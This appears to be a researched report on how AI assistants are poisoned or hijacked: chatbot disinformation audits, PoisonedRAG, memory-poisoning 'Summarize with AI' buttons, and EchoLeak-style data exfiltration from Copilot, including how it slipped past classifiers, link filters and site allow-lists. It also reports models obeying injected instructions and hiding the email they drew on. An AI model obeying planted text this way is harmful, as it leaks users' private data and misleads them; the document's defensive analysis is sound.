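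In a study for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine collected 3,000 answers from five models to examine a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created the foundation, and the EU has sanctioned it. According to InternetUA's summary, *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts the one-in-six figure but disputes the conclusion that Russia rigged websites for AI models to read. The objection has some force, since a count of chatbot answers is weak evidence of why somebody built a website.

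The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI chose questions on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. However, GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the model attributed it to Russian state media and warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34%).

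| Audit | Answers | What the questions covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from 10 chatbots | Claims spread by Pravda; neutral, leading and malicious wording | 33.55% repeated the claim, some with a caveat |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 from 4 chatbots | Broad and narrow Kremlin claims; yes-or-no wording | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | 3,000 from 5 models | Claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
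| NPR, July 2026 | 180 from 6 chatbots | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims; neutral and leading wording | About a quarter did not clearly debunk the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 from 2 models | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% and 34% presented it as true |

These figures shouldn't be read as a trend, because the questions and scoring changed each time and all of the auditors looked for subjects on which a chatbot might fail. The audits do suggest that the danger is concentrated in obscure questions. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, similarly found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

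Answers can also change from one attempt to the next, which a user who asks only once won't see. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the replies ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

### Telling training from retrieval

Dates give the best clue to how the false stories reached the chatbots. In NewsGuard's audit, a chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 for the story that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, and NewsGuard published its results the following month. Developers don't normally train a model on a new web page and release it that quickly, so the chatbot almost certainly fetched the article. Claude's answer about Volnoye likewise drew on Russian reports from 19 July 2026, weeks before GDI's test.

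Links are a weaker clue. A link shows that retrieval probably happened, but the answer may be based on something else, and Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. An answer without links may still have used retrieval. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

A more direct test is to switch web search off and ask again. If the false claim persists, it is in the model's weights or the model is guessing, and guessing is less likely if several runs give the same obscure details. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, and all the chatbots NPR tested had internet access, so neither audit can show whether a claim came from training or from search. Another option is to block the suspect sites. When GDI gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites, the number of answers whose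 search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the claim as before. The claim might have come from training or from sites that weren't on the list. NewsGuard had warned that blocking Pravda would leave the original sources untouched.

Some evidence suggests that web text can shift models' answers on political subjects through training. NPR reports that, in research by Wack and others, fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. False articles can presumably shift answers too. NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which models spoke more positively of China's government when asked in Chinese rather than English, apparently because the state controls so much of the Chinese-language media. Influence on this huge scale can happen even if nobody involved was thinking about AI.

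Pravda's material can reach training data through Common Crawl, where DFRLab found pro-Kremlin propaganda, and through Wikipedia, which developers commonly train on and where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network. It is less clear whether the material changes a finished model. Centrum.cz cites the 250-document experiment as evidence that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. But the backdoor in that experiment used a trigger that almost never appears in clean text, whereas a false story about the war in Ukraine has to compete with a great deal of accurate reporting.

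### How a few false documents can take over an answer

False documents can influence a model much more easily through retrieval, because the total amount of honest material hardly matters. A typical system searches its collection for the few passages closest to the question and puts only those into the model's context. If it takes five passages, an attacker who fills all five places controls everything the model receives on the subject, even if the collection holds a million honest documents.

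*PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 paper by Zou, Geng and colleagues, demonstrated this. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with fetched documents. A false passage must resemble the question closely enough for the search to select it, and must lead the model to the attacker's answer. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time when the researchers added five such passages for each chosen question to a collection of millions. They had picked the questions in advance and could put their passages straight into the collection. An attacker on the open web has to get past a search engine's ranking and can only guess what people will ask.

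GDI's results give some idea of how current models perform on the live web. Where reputable pages are missing, false ones face little competition. Newer models can sometimes notice this gap. In its answer about Volnoye, Claude added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it had no independent confirmation. But Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in only 60% of its answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 20%.

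A small firm's support bot also has data voids. Suppose the coffee-machine firm's assistant also searches a page of tips that customers can edit. A customer asks where to buy a seal for a discontinued machine, which the manual doesn't mention. Somebody has posted three tips under different names, all recommending the same fraudulent shop in wording much like the question. The search selects those three tips and a paragraph on cleaning, and the assistant recommends the shop on the firm's behalf. A filter for injected commands wouldn't catch the tips, because they contain none. Deleting one tip wouldn't help much, since the other two would still be there.

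The firm could have the vendor draw answers about suppliers, payments and safety only from pages that staff wrote. It could also publish its own answer to the question about the seal. The search could then find an accurate answer, although the model may still have to choose between conflicting passages.

The person who posts such tips is more likely to be selling something than working for a government. An industry called generative engine optimisation works to get clients' content into AI answers, and in *AI Manipulation* Miller counts more than 50 companies in it. His co-author Hannah Perry told Euronews (2026) that material made for language models includes new marketing content and edits to Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Miller stressed that the research does not accuse these companies of information warfare. Most of what they do is advertising, but a competitor could use the same methods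 to spread a false claim about a small firm that few reputable pages mention.

### Corrupted pages as protest

Some people publish corrupted material because they object to AI companies taking their work. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago built for artists. It makes barely noticeable changes to an image that teach an image generator the wrong association, so that a request for a dog might eventually produce a cat. In the researchers' own training runs, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, produced for a chosen prompt. These results show that the method can work, but they are not evidence that it has damaged a product on sale or that it would affect the text models that answer customers' emails.

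Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, targets AI companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Futurism describes it as an attempt to trick the crawlers into collecting data that sabotages models, and cites a source who told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. Futurism says the project could in theory do serious damage if enough sites took part. Graf and colleagues' results on filtering and rewriting give some reason to doubt this, at least where the poison is gibberish.

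The protesters' choices also limit the effect. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an unaffiliated add-on for forum software, serves corrupted pages to crawlers. By default it also lists these pages in robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, so it affects only crawlers that ignore the file.

Protesters could test whether any of this works, though it would be difficult. They could publish a distinctive false statement that appears nowhere else, wait for a new model, and ask it about the statement with web search off. If the model reproduced the statement, that would be good evidence that the page had been included in its training data, but it would fall well short of showing that the model had become worse at anything.

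None of the audits described above confirms a training-data attack on a deployed commercial language model. They could not easily have done so, because the auditors questioned finished products from outside, often with web search on. The real cases that NIST lists, such as Tay, all predate today's chatbots. Attacks may still have succeeded, since developers rarely let outsiders inspect their training data and the auditors were not looking for backdoors.

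## Website buttons that alter an assistant's memory

A company that wants AI assistants to favour it can try to change what one user's assistant remembers, without waiting for a developer to train a model on its web pages. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies, which were ordinary businesses, had tried this, typically with website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button instructs the visitor's assistant to summarise a page and also to remember the company as, say, a trusted source. This is memory poisoning for commercial ends, and Microsoft calls it AI recommendation poisoning.

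### From a click to a recommendation

Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt. The web address begins with the assistant's domain and ends with the text of the prompt, much as a link can open a search engine with the query already filled in. If a visitor is signed in when they click the link, the assistant opens in their account with the prompt in the input box. Some assistants then run the prompt without waiting for the visitor to press send.

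Suppose the office manager of the coffee-machine firm is reading an article about packing fragile goods on a delivery broker's website, and clicks the summary button. The button sends her assistant a request to summarise the article and to remember the broker as a trusted source on shipping. The assistant writes the summary and saves a note. Six weeks later she asks it to compare couriers for 40 machines a month, without mentioning the broker. The assistant's software searches for relevant notes, finds the one about shipping and adds it to the context. Nothing in the note shows that the broker wrote it, so it looks like a preference she once expressed. If the model ranks the broker first, and the broker charges £1.50 a parcel more than an equally good rival, the firm pays an extra £720 a year, even though she may never have read a false statement.

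Microsoft demonstrated the first half of this sequence with an invented website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots, which end with a memory entry that records the site's claim about itself as a user preference, listing the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. The demonstration didn't show the entry biasing a later answer.

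The instructions are only partly hidden, although Microsoft calls them hidden. Users can see the prompt in the link's address when they hover over the button, and again in the input box after they click. But someone who wants a summary has little reason to read either.

### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found at least 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. One of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of marketing copy, and one promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website.

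Some reports confuse the number of prompts with the number of companies. For instance, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* says that over 50 companies were involved.

The figure of 31 is best read as a minimum, because the researchers looked at links in email and would have missed a button on a page that nobody had shared by email. They also didn't say how many links they reviewed in total, so the count can't show how common the practice is.

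Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether anyone received different advice or bought anything as a result. Its stories about a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider, and a small business owner who puts the reserves into cryptocurrency, are illustrations. The OECD's page classes the case as one in which harm has occurred because Microsoft tracked real attempts, but attempts alone don't show that anyone was harmed.

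### Why this is both injection and lasting corruption

These buttons use an unusual form of prompt injection, in which the text arrives in the user's own input box instead of in a page the assistant reads. Microsoft says Copilot's protections include software that distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content. If a link prefills the company's request, that software could mistake it for the user's own instruction.

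The result is closer to data poisoning, since the bias outlasts the content that caused it. But the model's weights don't change, and the note affects only the account that stored it. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, says the attack differs from ordinary injection because a planted fact may resurface weeks later "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with".

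Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that the attacker needs only one successful write to the assistant's memory. But for the attack to work, the assistant must save something, the saved text must contain what the attacker wants, and a later question must prompt the assistant to retrieve it.

The buttons are a crude attack in Dash and colleagues' classification, because they contain an explicit command to remember, which a filter can look for. But many assistants also have standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant, so a page can present a false "fact" that looks worth keeping without including a command. Dash and colleagues found that, partly for this reason, existing defences against prompt injection don't fully protect against memory poisoning. The distinction has mattered more since June 2026, when OpenAI introduced a new version of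 ChatGPT's memory that draws on ordinary conversation without being asked to remember.

### Which assistants the companies targeted, and what protects them

The companies targeted Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Microsoft's screenshot of one real website shows a row of six buttons, including one for Google's AI. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot.

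Giri's web page *AI Memory Poisoning in the Wild*, an individual's work in the version available by June 2026, gives a rough comparison of assistants. According to Giri, Google and Microsoft had stopped Gemini and Copilot from running prefilled prompts, while Claude filled in the text but displayed a warning and waited for the user to send it. Giri found that ChatGPT, Grok and Mistral's assistant ran the prompt without a warning. Nobody has reviewed this work, and Giri tells visitors to press send, which seems inconsistent with the claim that some assistants send the prompt automatically. Products also change quickly, so an organisation would need to check an assistant's current behaviour rather than rely on this list to choose a safe one.

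Even if prefilled prompts were blocked, an assistant could still pick up instructions from the page itself. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested a consumer assistant with a seller's sentence that steered buyers towards a more expensive product. The assistant rejected the sentence in all eight trials when researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it when it was fetched from a product listing. The test didn't involve memory, but it shows that a defence can work on one route into the assistant's context and fail on another.

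### Whether a planted note changes later answers

Later experiments have measured what Microsoft didn't, though on test systems and not on people who clicked a button.

Dash and colleagues attacked two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, with an average success rate of about 50%. The agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, placed instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, and got GPT-5.5 to store a false note about the user in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, storing only 15 of the 200 notes meant to influence an agent's actions. With a separate program managing the memory, the whole chain, from the document to altered behaviour in a later conversation, worked in 41% to 74% of the tests of conversational behaviour. These figures probably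 flatter the attacker. The team had one model write attack texts and another criticise them until they worked on many documents, which is more effort than a marketing plugin makes. (The plugin has its own advantage, in that its text arrives as though the user had typed it.)

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the office manager's situation. A user asks a model for a two-line summary of a local news article. Cahyono has added one visible line to the article, addressed to AI assistants, which claims that the user wants very short answers without warnings. The model then writes its memory notes, and in a new session it answers an everyday question unrelated to the article. Two other models judge whether the answer leaves out a critical point, meaning information that would protect the user or change their decision.

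| Model | How often it saved a note preferring brevity | Later answers missing a critical point, after the ordinary article | The same, after the article with the added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 21% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 7% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 65% | 11% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | Low | No clear change |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | Low | No clear change |

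The 65% figure for GLM overstates the attack's effect, because the model also saved a similar note in 45% of runs with the ordinary article. It apparently treated the request for a two-line summary as a lasting preference. The wording about warnings appeared in 56% of GLM's runs with the added line and in none without it.

One question came from a user with an attached garage who wanted to run a generator out of the rain. Gemini normally gave a 333-word answer that began by warning against running it indoors or in the garage. With the planted note in memory, its entire answer was "Under an eave or awning." That advice might be sound, so checking it for false statements wouldn't reveal that the carbon monoxide warning was missing.

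Cahyono also included 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. After the planted line, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 80% of answers and DeepSeek did so in 95%, while neither did with neutral memory. A firm choosing a supplier needs that trade-off explained. But the planted line was about style and named no brand. Cahyono also ran the models through a programming interface with a simple memory he designed, so the percentages don't apply directly to the consumer apps. None of these experiments followed a real purchase.

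### Inspecting and clearing an assistant's memory

ChatGPT's memory controls are in Settings, under Personalization and then Memory. Depending on the account, the user sees a list of saved memories, a summary, or both. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit things, so an unremarkable summary doesn't prove the memory is clean. ChatGPT also sometimes lists the sources it used to personalise an answer, but that list can be incomplete too.

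Deleting the note may not be enough, because ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, and the chat that the button opened would still be in the office manager's history. OpenAI advises deleting both the note and the chat, and checking archived chats too. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, and if she turned it on again, ChatGPT could form new memories from them.

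Microsoft 365 Copilot users can delete individual saved memories or turn the feature off under Settings > Chat > Copilot chat > Manage settings > Personalization > Saved memories.

Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant why it recommends something and what its references are. That may expose a planted note, but the same model writes the explanation with the same note in its context. A better check in ChatGPT is to ask the question again in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized", which uses no existing memories. She should ask several times each way, because one changed answer is very little evidence of a planted note. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* mentions research by the company SparkToro in which AI brand recommendations varied across nearly every query. Temporary chats also don't create memories, so they are a sensible place to summarise an unfamiliar page.

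ChatGPT Business also has memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, so organisations that use it still need to take all these steps. Each member of staff has to check their own account.

### Small firms as the senders

The coffee-machine firm might also put such a button on its own website. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) named the method CiteMET and presented it as a remedy for falling search traffic. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* promises to "build your brand into AI memory". Microsoft traced the prompts to a free code package called CiteMET and to a point-and-click link maker, and noted that website plugins do the same job. A shop owner could install a plugin to offer summaries without ever reading the prompt it sends.

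Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, defends the buttons in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*. He condemns concealed instructions, but argues that a visible prompt the reader chooses to run is more like a bookmark than an injection, and affects nobody else's assistant. This defence is fair for a button labelled "Remember this site", but much weaker for one labelled "Summarize", because the reader has agreed only to a summary. One prompt he recommends asks for a summary and then has the assistant associate the blog with expertise in its subject, which is very close to the wording Microsoft objected to.

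It is also unclear whether the sender gains much. Markee reports that visits from ChatGPT to one prominent food blog rose from 232 to 1,835 between comparable five-month periods, but the blog had added written summaries along with the buttons, and its traffic from ChatGPT might have grown anyway. He acknowledges that there is no evidence that buttons directly improve search rankings or citations by AI systems. On the blog's recipe pages, readers clicked only 745 times for summaries and 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, which a button can offer without asking the assistant to remember anything.

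## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and both small and large firms buy it. Researchers showed that an outsider could email an employee, wait for the employee to ask Copilot a question, and receive internal data that Copilot had looked up for the answer. Unlike a "Summarize with AI" button, the email worked without anyone clicking on it. The researchers reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it, and neither knows of a customer who lost data this way.

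### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the work of the researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security. When a user asks a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the model's context. Only people inside the organisation can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email the mailbox it searches.

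Suppose the coffee-machine firm has Copilot, and a stranger sends the office manager a long, dull email about office procedures. She ignores it. A week later she asks Copilot how much notice a technician has to give. Copilot's search returns the technician's contract, which includes his salary, and a passage from the stranger's email that mentions notice periods. The passage also contains an instruction to put the most sensitive detail available into a web address. The model follows this instruction and adds a picture to its answer, with the salary in the picture's address. To display the picture, her browser sends a request containing the salary to the stranger's server, which can log it. The office manager sees her answer and perhaps a broken image.

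"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, but she does have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing one long email about many office subjects, because search systems often split a long text into passages and match each one separately. The team didn't know how Copilot's search worked. Ravia says that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no attack success rate. The attacker could get only what was in Copilot's context, such as the retrieved documents and earlier messages in the chat.

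### Which protections failed

Microsoft had trained a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by writing the email as if to a human colleague, with no mention of AI. Business email is full of requests to look something up and pass it on, so a classifier strict enough to block this email would also block many legitimate ones.

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, nothing separated the email from the internal documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directed how the model used data from inside it. This is the confused deputy that David C describes, because Copilot had the right to open a contract that the stranger had no right to open.

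The other protections should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot deleted links to outside websites from its answers, but the model could write links in several forms, and the filter missed some of them. With that gap alone, the victim would still have had to click a link. But the filter missed the same forms for pictures, which browsers load without a click.

The browser also enforced a content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load material from. The attacker's server wasn't on Copilot's list, but many Microsoft services were. Aim Labs first found a SharePoint feature that passed requests to an outside server, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found a Teams service that did so without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server.

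Copilot also normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have led the victim to the strange email. The attacker included an instruction asking the email's reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out.

The faults in the link filter and the list of permitted sites are ordinary web security flaws, and a developer can fix each one once someone points it out. It is much harder to stop Copilot mixing outside instructions with internal data, for the reasons David C gives.

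### The repair, and the evidence on harm

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft began repairs in April and finished them on its own servers in May. On 11 June it published an advisory under CVE-2025-32711 (CVE numbers identify publicly disclosed software flaws). A copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes the flaw as fully mitigated and unexploited, with no action needed from customers.

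Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the repair. At most, a firm could have limited the damage by restricting which files each employee, and therefore each employee's Copilot, could open. Microsoft knew of the flaw for about five months before its customers did. Such a delay is normal, since an early announcement would also have told attackers, but it means a small firm can't assume an assistant is safe just because it has seen no warnings.

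Microsoft told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers, and this is the main evidence that nobody was harmed. Unlike outsiders, Microsoft was in a good position to check, because stolen data would have passed through servers it runs. A victim would have seen few signs of an attack.

Reports often quote EchoLeak's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft assigned that score, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gives 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. Both scores estimate how serious an attack could be, not how many attacks took place.

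Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, which suggests more than happened. The system was real, but the attackers were researchers, and the same paper says that private disclosure prevented harm. The paper also includes a chart of which defences would have blocked which step. The chart is best read as informed opinion, because Reddy and Gujral worked only from public material and ran no tests, although one sentence attributes the results to "our tests". They also report, without confirmation from Microsoft, that Copilot now strips the troublesome kinds of link and picture from incoming outside content.

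### The same weakness through other routes

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), published on the day of the disclosure, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison, a programmer, calls the underlying conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Microsoft's fix closed one route for sending data out of Copilot. The assistant still reads private files and strangers' emails, as it is designed to, so anyone who finds another route can build a similar attack.

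Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes a phishing email that made Copilot fetch messages from the inbox and hide them in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Researchers, several of them at the security company Varonis, have found more since EchoLeak.

| Flaw and when it became public | Product | Where the instructions came from | How data could leave | What the user had to do |
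|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | A picture request relayed by Teams | Ask Copilot a question |
| ShadowLeak, September 2025 | ChatGPT Deep Research connected to Gmail | Hidden text in an email | A web request from OpenAI's servers | Run the research agent |
| Diagram flaw, October 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | White text in a spreadsheet | A clickable diagram | Ask for a summary, then click |
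| Reprompt, January 2026 | Microsoft Copilot | A link with a prompt in it | Repeated requests to the attacker's server | Click the link |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | A link with a prompt in it | A request relayed by Bing | Click the link |

SearchLeak is the attack most similar to EchoLeak. TechRadar explains that it bypassed the content security policy through Bing, another Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes among the data at risk. According to The Next Web, ordinary phishing filters would probably not have flagged the malicious link, because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address.

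A list of trusted sites can fail even when no service on it relays requests. In ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce assistant, researchers found that a domain on the list had expired and bought it for $5. The assistant was still allowed to send data to that domain, which now belonged to the researchers.

ShadowLeak poses a different difficulty because the research agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the request might never have appeared in the victim's browser or the company's own monitoring. The diagram flaw, which Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* attributes to the researcher Adam Logue, used Copilot's ability to draw diagrams containing links, a feature that few people would associate with sending data.

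Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch used the same trick as the memory buttons, a link that fills in the assistant's input box, but to steal data. CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis reported it to Microsoft in December 2025, and patches arrived on 18 August 2026, more than eight months later, according to Varonis' *CoSnitch*. Alger (2026), in *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted*, reports that the researchers learned of the flaw by questioning Copilot itself. A small firm whose staff use personal accounts for work would have been exposed even if it had bought nothing.

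Most of the later Copilot flaws needed a click, which could mean that Microsoft has made fully automatic attacks harder. But STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot injection flaw, disclosed four months after EchoLeak, that also scored 9.3 and needed no action from the user. Published flaws can't settle whether these attacks have become harder, because which flaws are found depends on where researchers happened to look. The accounts above include no confirmed victim of any Copilot flaw disclosed after EchoLeak.

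### The promptware kill chain

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that "prompt injection" is too narrow a name for attacks like these, because getting the text into the context is only the start. It proposes "promptware", meaning prompts engineered to behave like malware (malicious software such as viruses and spyware), and describes a seven-stage kill chain for it. A kill chain lists the steps an attacker takes to reach a goal, and defenders use it to look for places to interrupt an attack.

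| Stage | What it means for an AI system | EchoLeak, as Brodt and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | The email |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid | Copilot's automatic mixing of the email with other retrieved material |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what data and tools it can reach | Absent |
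| Persistence | The text survives for later use, in a stored document or the assistant's memory | The email stays in the mailbox |
| Command and control | The system keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Absent |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs, agents or users | Absent |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted, such as data, money or control of a computer | Data sent out |

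An attack can skip stages or combine them. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack, but two of the stages are a stretch. The paper equates privilege escalation with jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules, but Copilot broke no such rule when it combined an email with a contract. Persistence is also a weak fit, because any email stays in the mailbox until somebody deletes it. On a stricter reading, EchoLeak has two stages, getting in and getting data out.

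Brodt and colleagues apply the stages to 36 "incidents and studies" from February 2023 to January 2026. Nearly all of them are researchers' demonstrations, like EchoLeak, and some have targets as general as "multi-agent systems". One case involved Freysa, an AI agent in a public game that invited people to talk it into handing over cryptocurrency. In November 2024 somebody succeeded and got $47,000, which Brodt and colleagues describe as the first case with a real financial impact. The 36 cases therefore show what attackers could do, but provide very little evidence of how often anyone has been harmed.

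The paper also reports a trend towards longer attacks. None of the three attacks from 2023 covered more than three stages, whereas 15 of the 21 from 2025 and 2026 covered at least four. (The total with four or more is 21 in the abstract and 22 in the paper's table.) No attack covered more than five. Part of the trend is probably real, because assistants have gained memory and more connections, which let an attack persist and spread. But three cases are too few for a reliable baseline, the team chose prominent examples, and researchers who want attention have a reason to build more elaborate demonstrations each year.

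### Whether it helps to think of injection as malware

The comparison is most useful for planning. Berkman Klein Center (2026), summarising an essay by the same four people, says they recommend assuming the attacker will get in and concentrating on the later steps. EchoLeak supports this advice. No classifier can anticipate every way of wording an email, but a stricter list of permitted sites would have stopped the automatic leak whatever the wording. The seven stages are of limited help in finding that weak point, though, because the link filter, the pictures and the list of sites all fall within the last stage.

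The word "malware" could also mislead a small firm into expecting antivirus software to handle the problem. Malware is usually code, which a scanner can compare with known examples. The EchoLeak email had no attachment and no code, only sentences that would have been harmless in a mailbox without an assistant. An attack like it would leave no infected computer to clean. Injected instructions also do not work every time, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge when they compare them with older attacks.

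In *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, the security company Kodem welcomes the framework but thinks it leans too heavily on malware and doesn't specify the design changes that would prevent harm. The second criticism mostly doesn't apply to the four-author version, which reviews about 20 kinds of defence, many of them changes to a system's design. That version's subtitle also makes a slightly more modest claim. It calls prompt injections a "Malware Delivery Mechanism", whereas in January the subtitle of *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) said they had evolved into "a Multi-Step Malware".

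Malware is a better comparison for attacks that last or spread. ZombieAgent, a January 2026 demonstration against ChatGPT, started with an email or file, stored its instructions in the assistant's memory and could copy itself to other users. Reprompt kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server. A firm dealing with either would need to find out what the attack had left behind and where else it had gone, as it would with a virus. EchoLeak left nothing behind except the email, so the confused deputy is a better comparison for it.

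## Hidden instructions on the public web and how often agents obey them

Demonstrations like EchoLeak can't show how much hostile text AI systems encounter in ordinary use. Several teams have since searched the public web for hidden instructions, and some have measured how often models obey them. The instructions are rare, and many come from site owners who want to keep bots away. Measured obedience rates vary widely, partly because the tests differ so much.

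### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and used a program to search for them. Two reviewers then judged the matches, taking similar ones in groups. Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl were real injections, because tutorials, news articles and code samples about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

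The team confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million addresses. The paper's headline total of roughly 15,300 instructions also includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The team found these by searching for the suspicious phrases, so they help describe what people write but can't show how common it is.

Counting pages also gives a lot of weight to a few websites, because a site operator can put a line on a thousand pages at once by adding it to a template. In the combined data, all 1,463 pages that carry one particular request for a story come from two hosts. The Common Crawl result counted by website is 285 hosts out of 24.8 million, or about one in 87,000.

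Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a keyword search finds only wording someone thought to look for. It misses most instructions in other languages, disguised text, text inside images, and anything phrased as ordinary prose. It would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which Aim Labs wrote as if to a human colleague. A malicious site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl's crawler a harmless page. The archive contains little from behind logins and nothing from private mailboxes, where the coffee-machine firm's assistant does most of its reading.

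However, about half of the 15,300 instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. An assistant that receives only the text of a page never reads these headers, so it would encounter fewer instructions than the page count suggests.

### What the instructions ask for

Most of the instructions are copies of one another. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, and 54 of those covered 95% of cases. The most common one, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction to return random numbers. The table groups the instructions from all three data sources by apparent purpose, and some count under more than one.

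| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Output random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Don't reuse this page or train on it |
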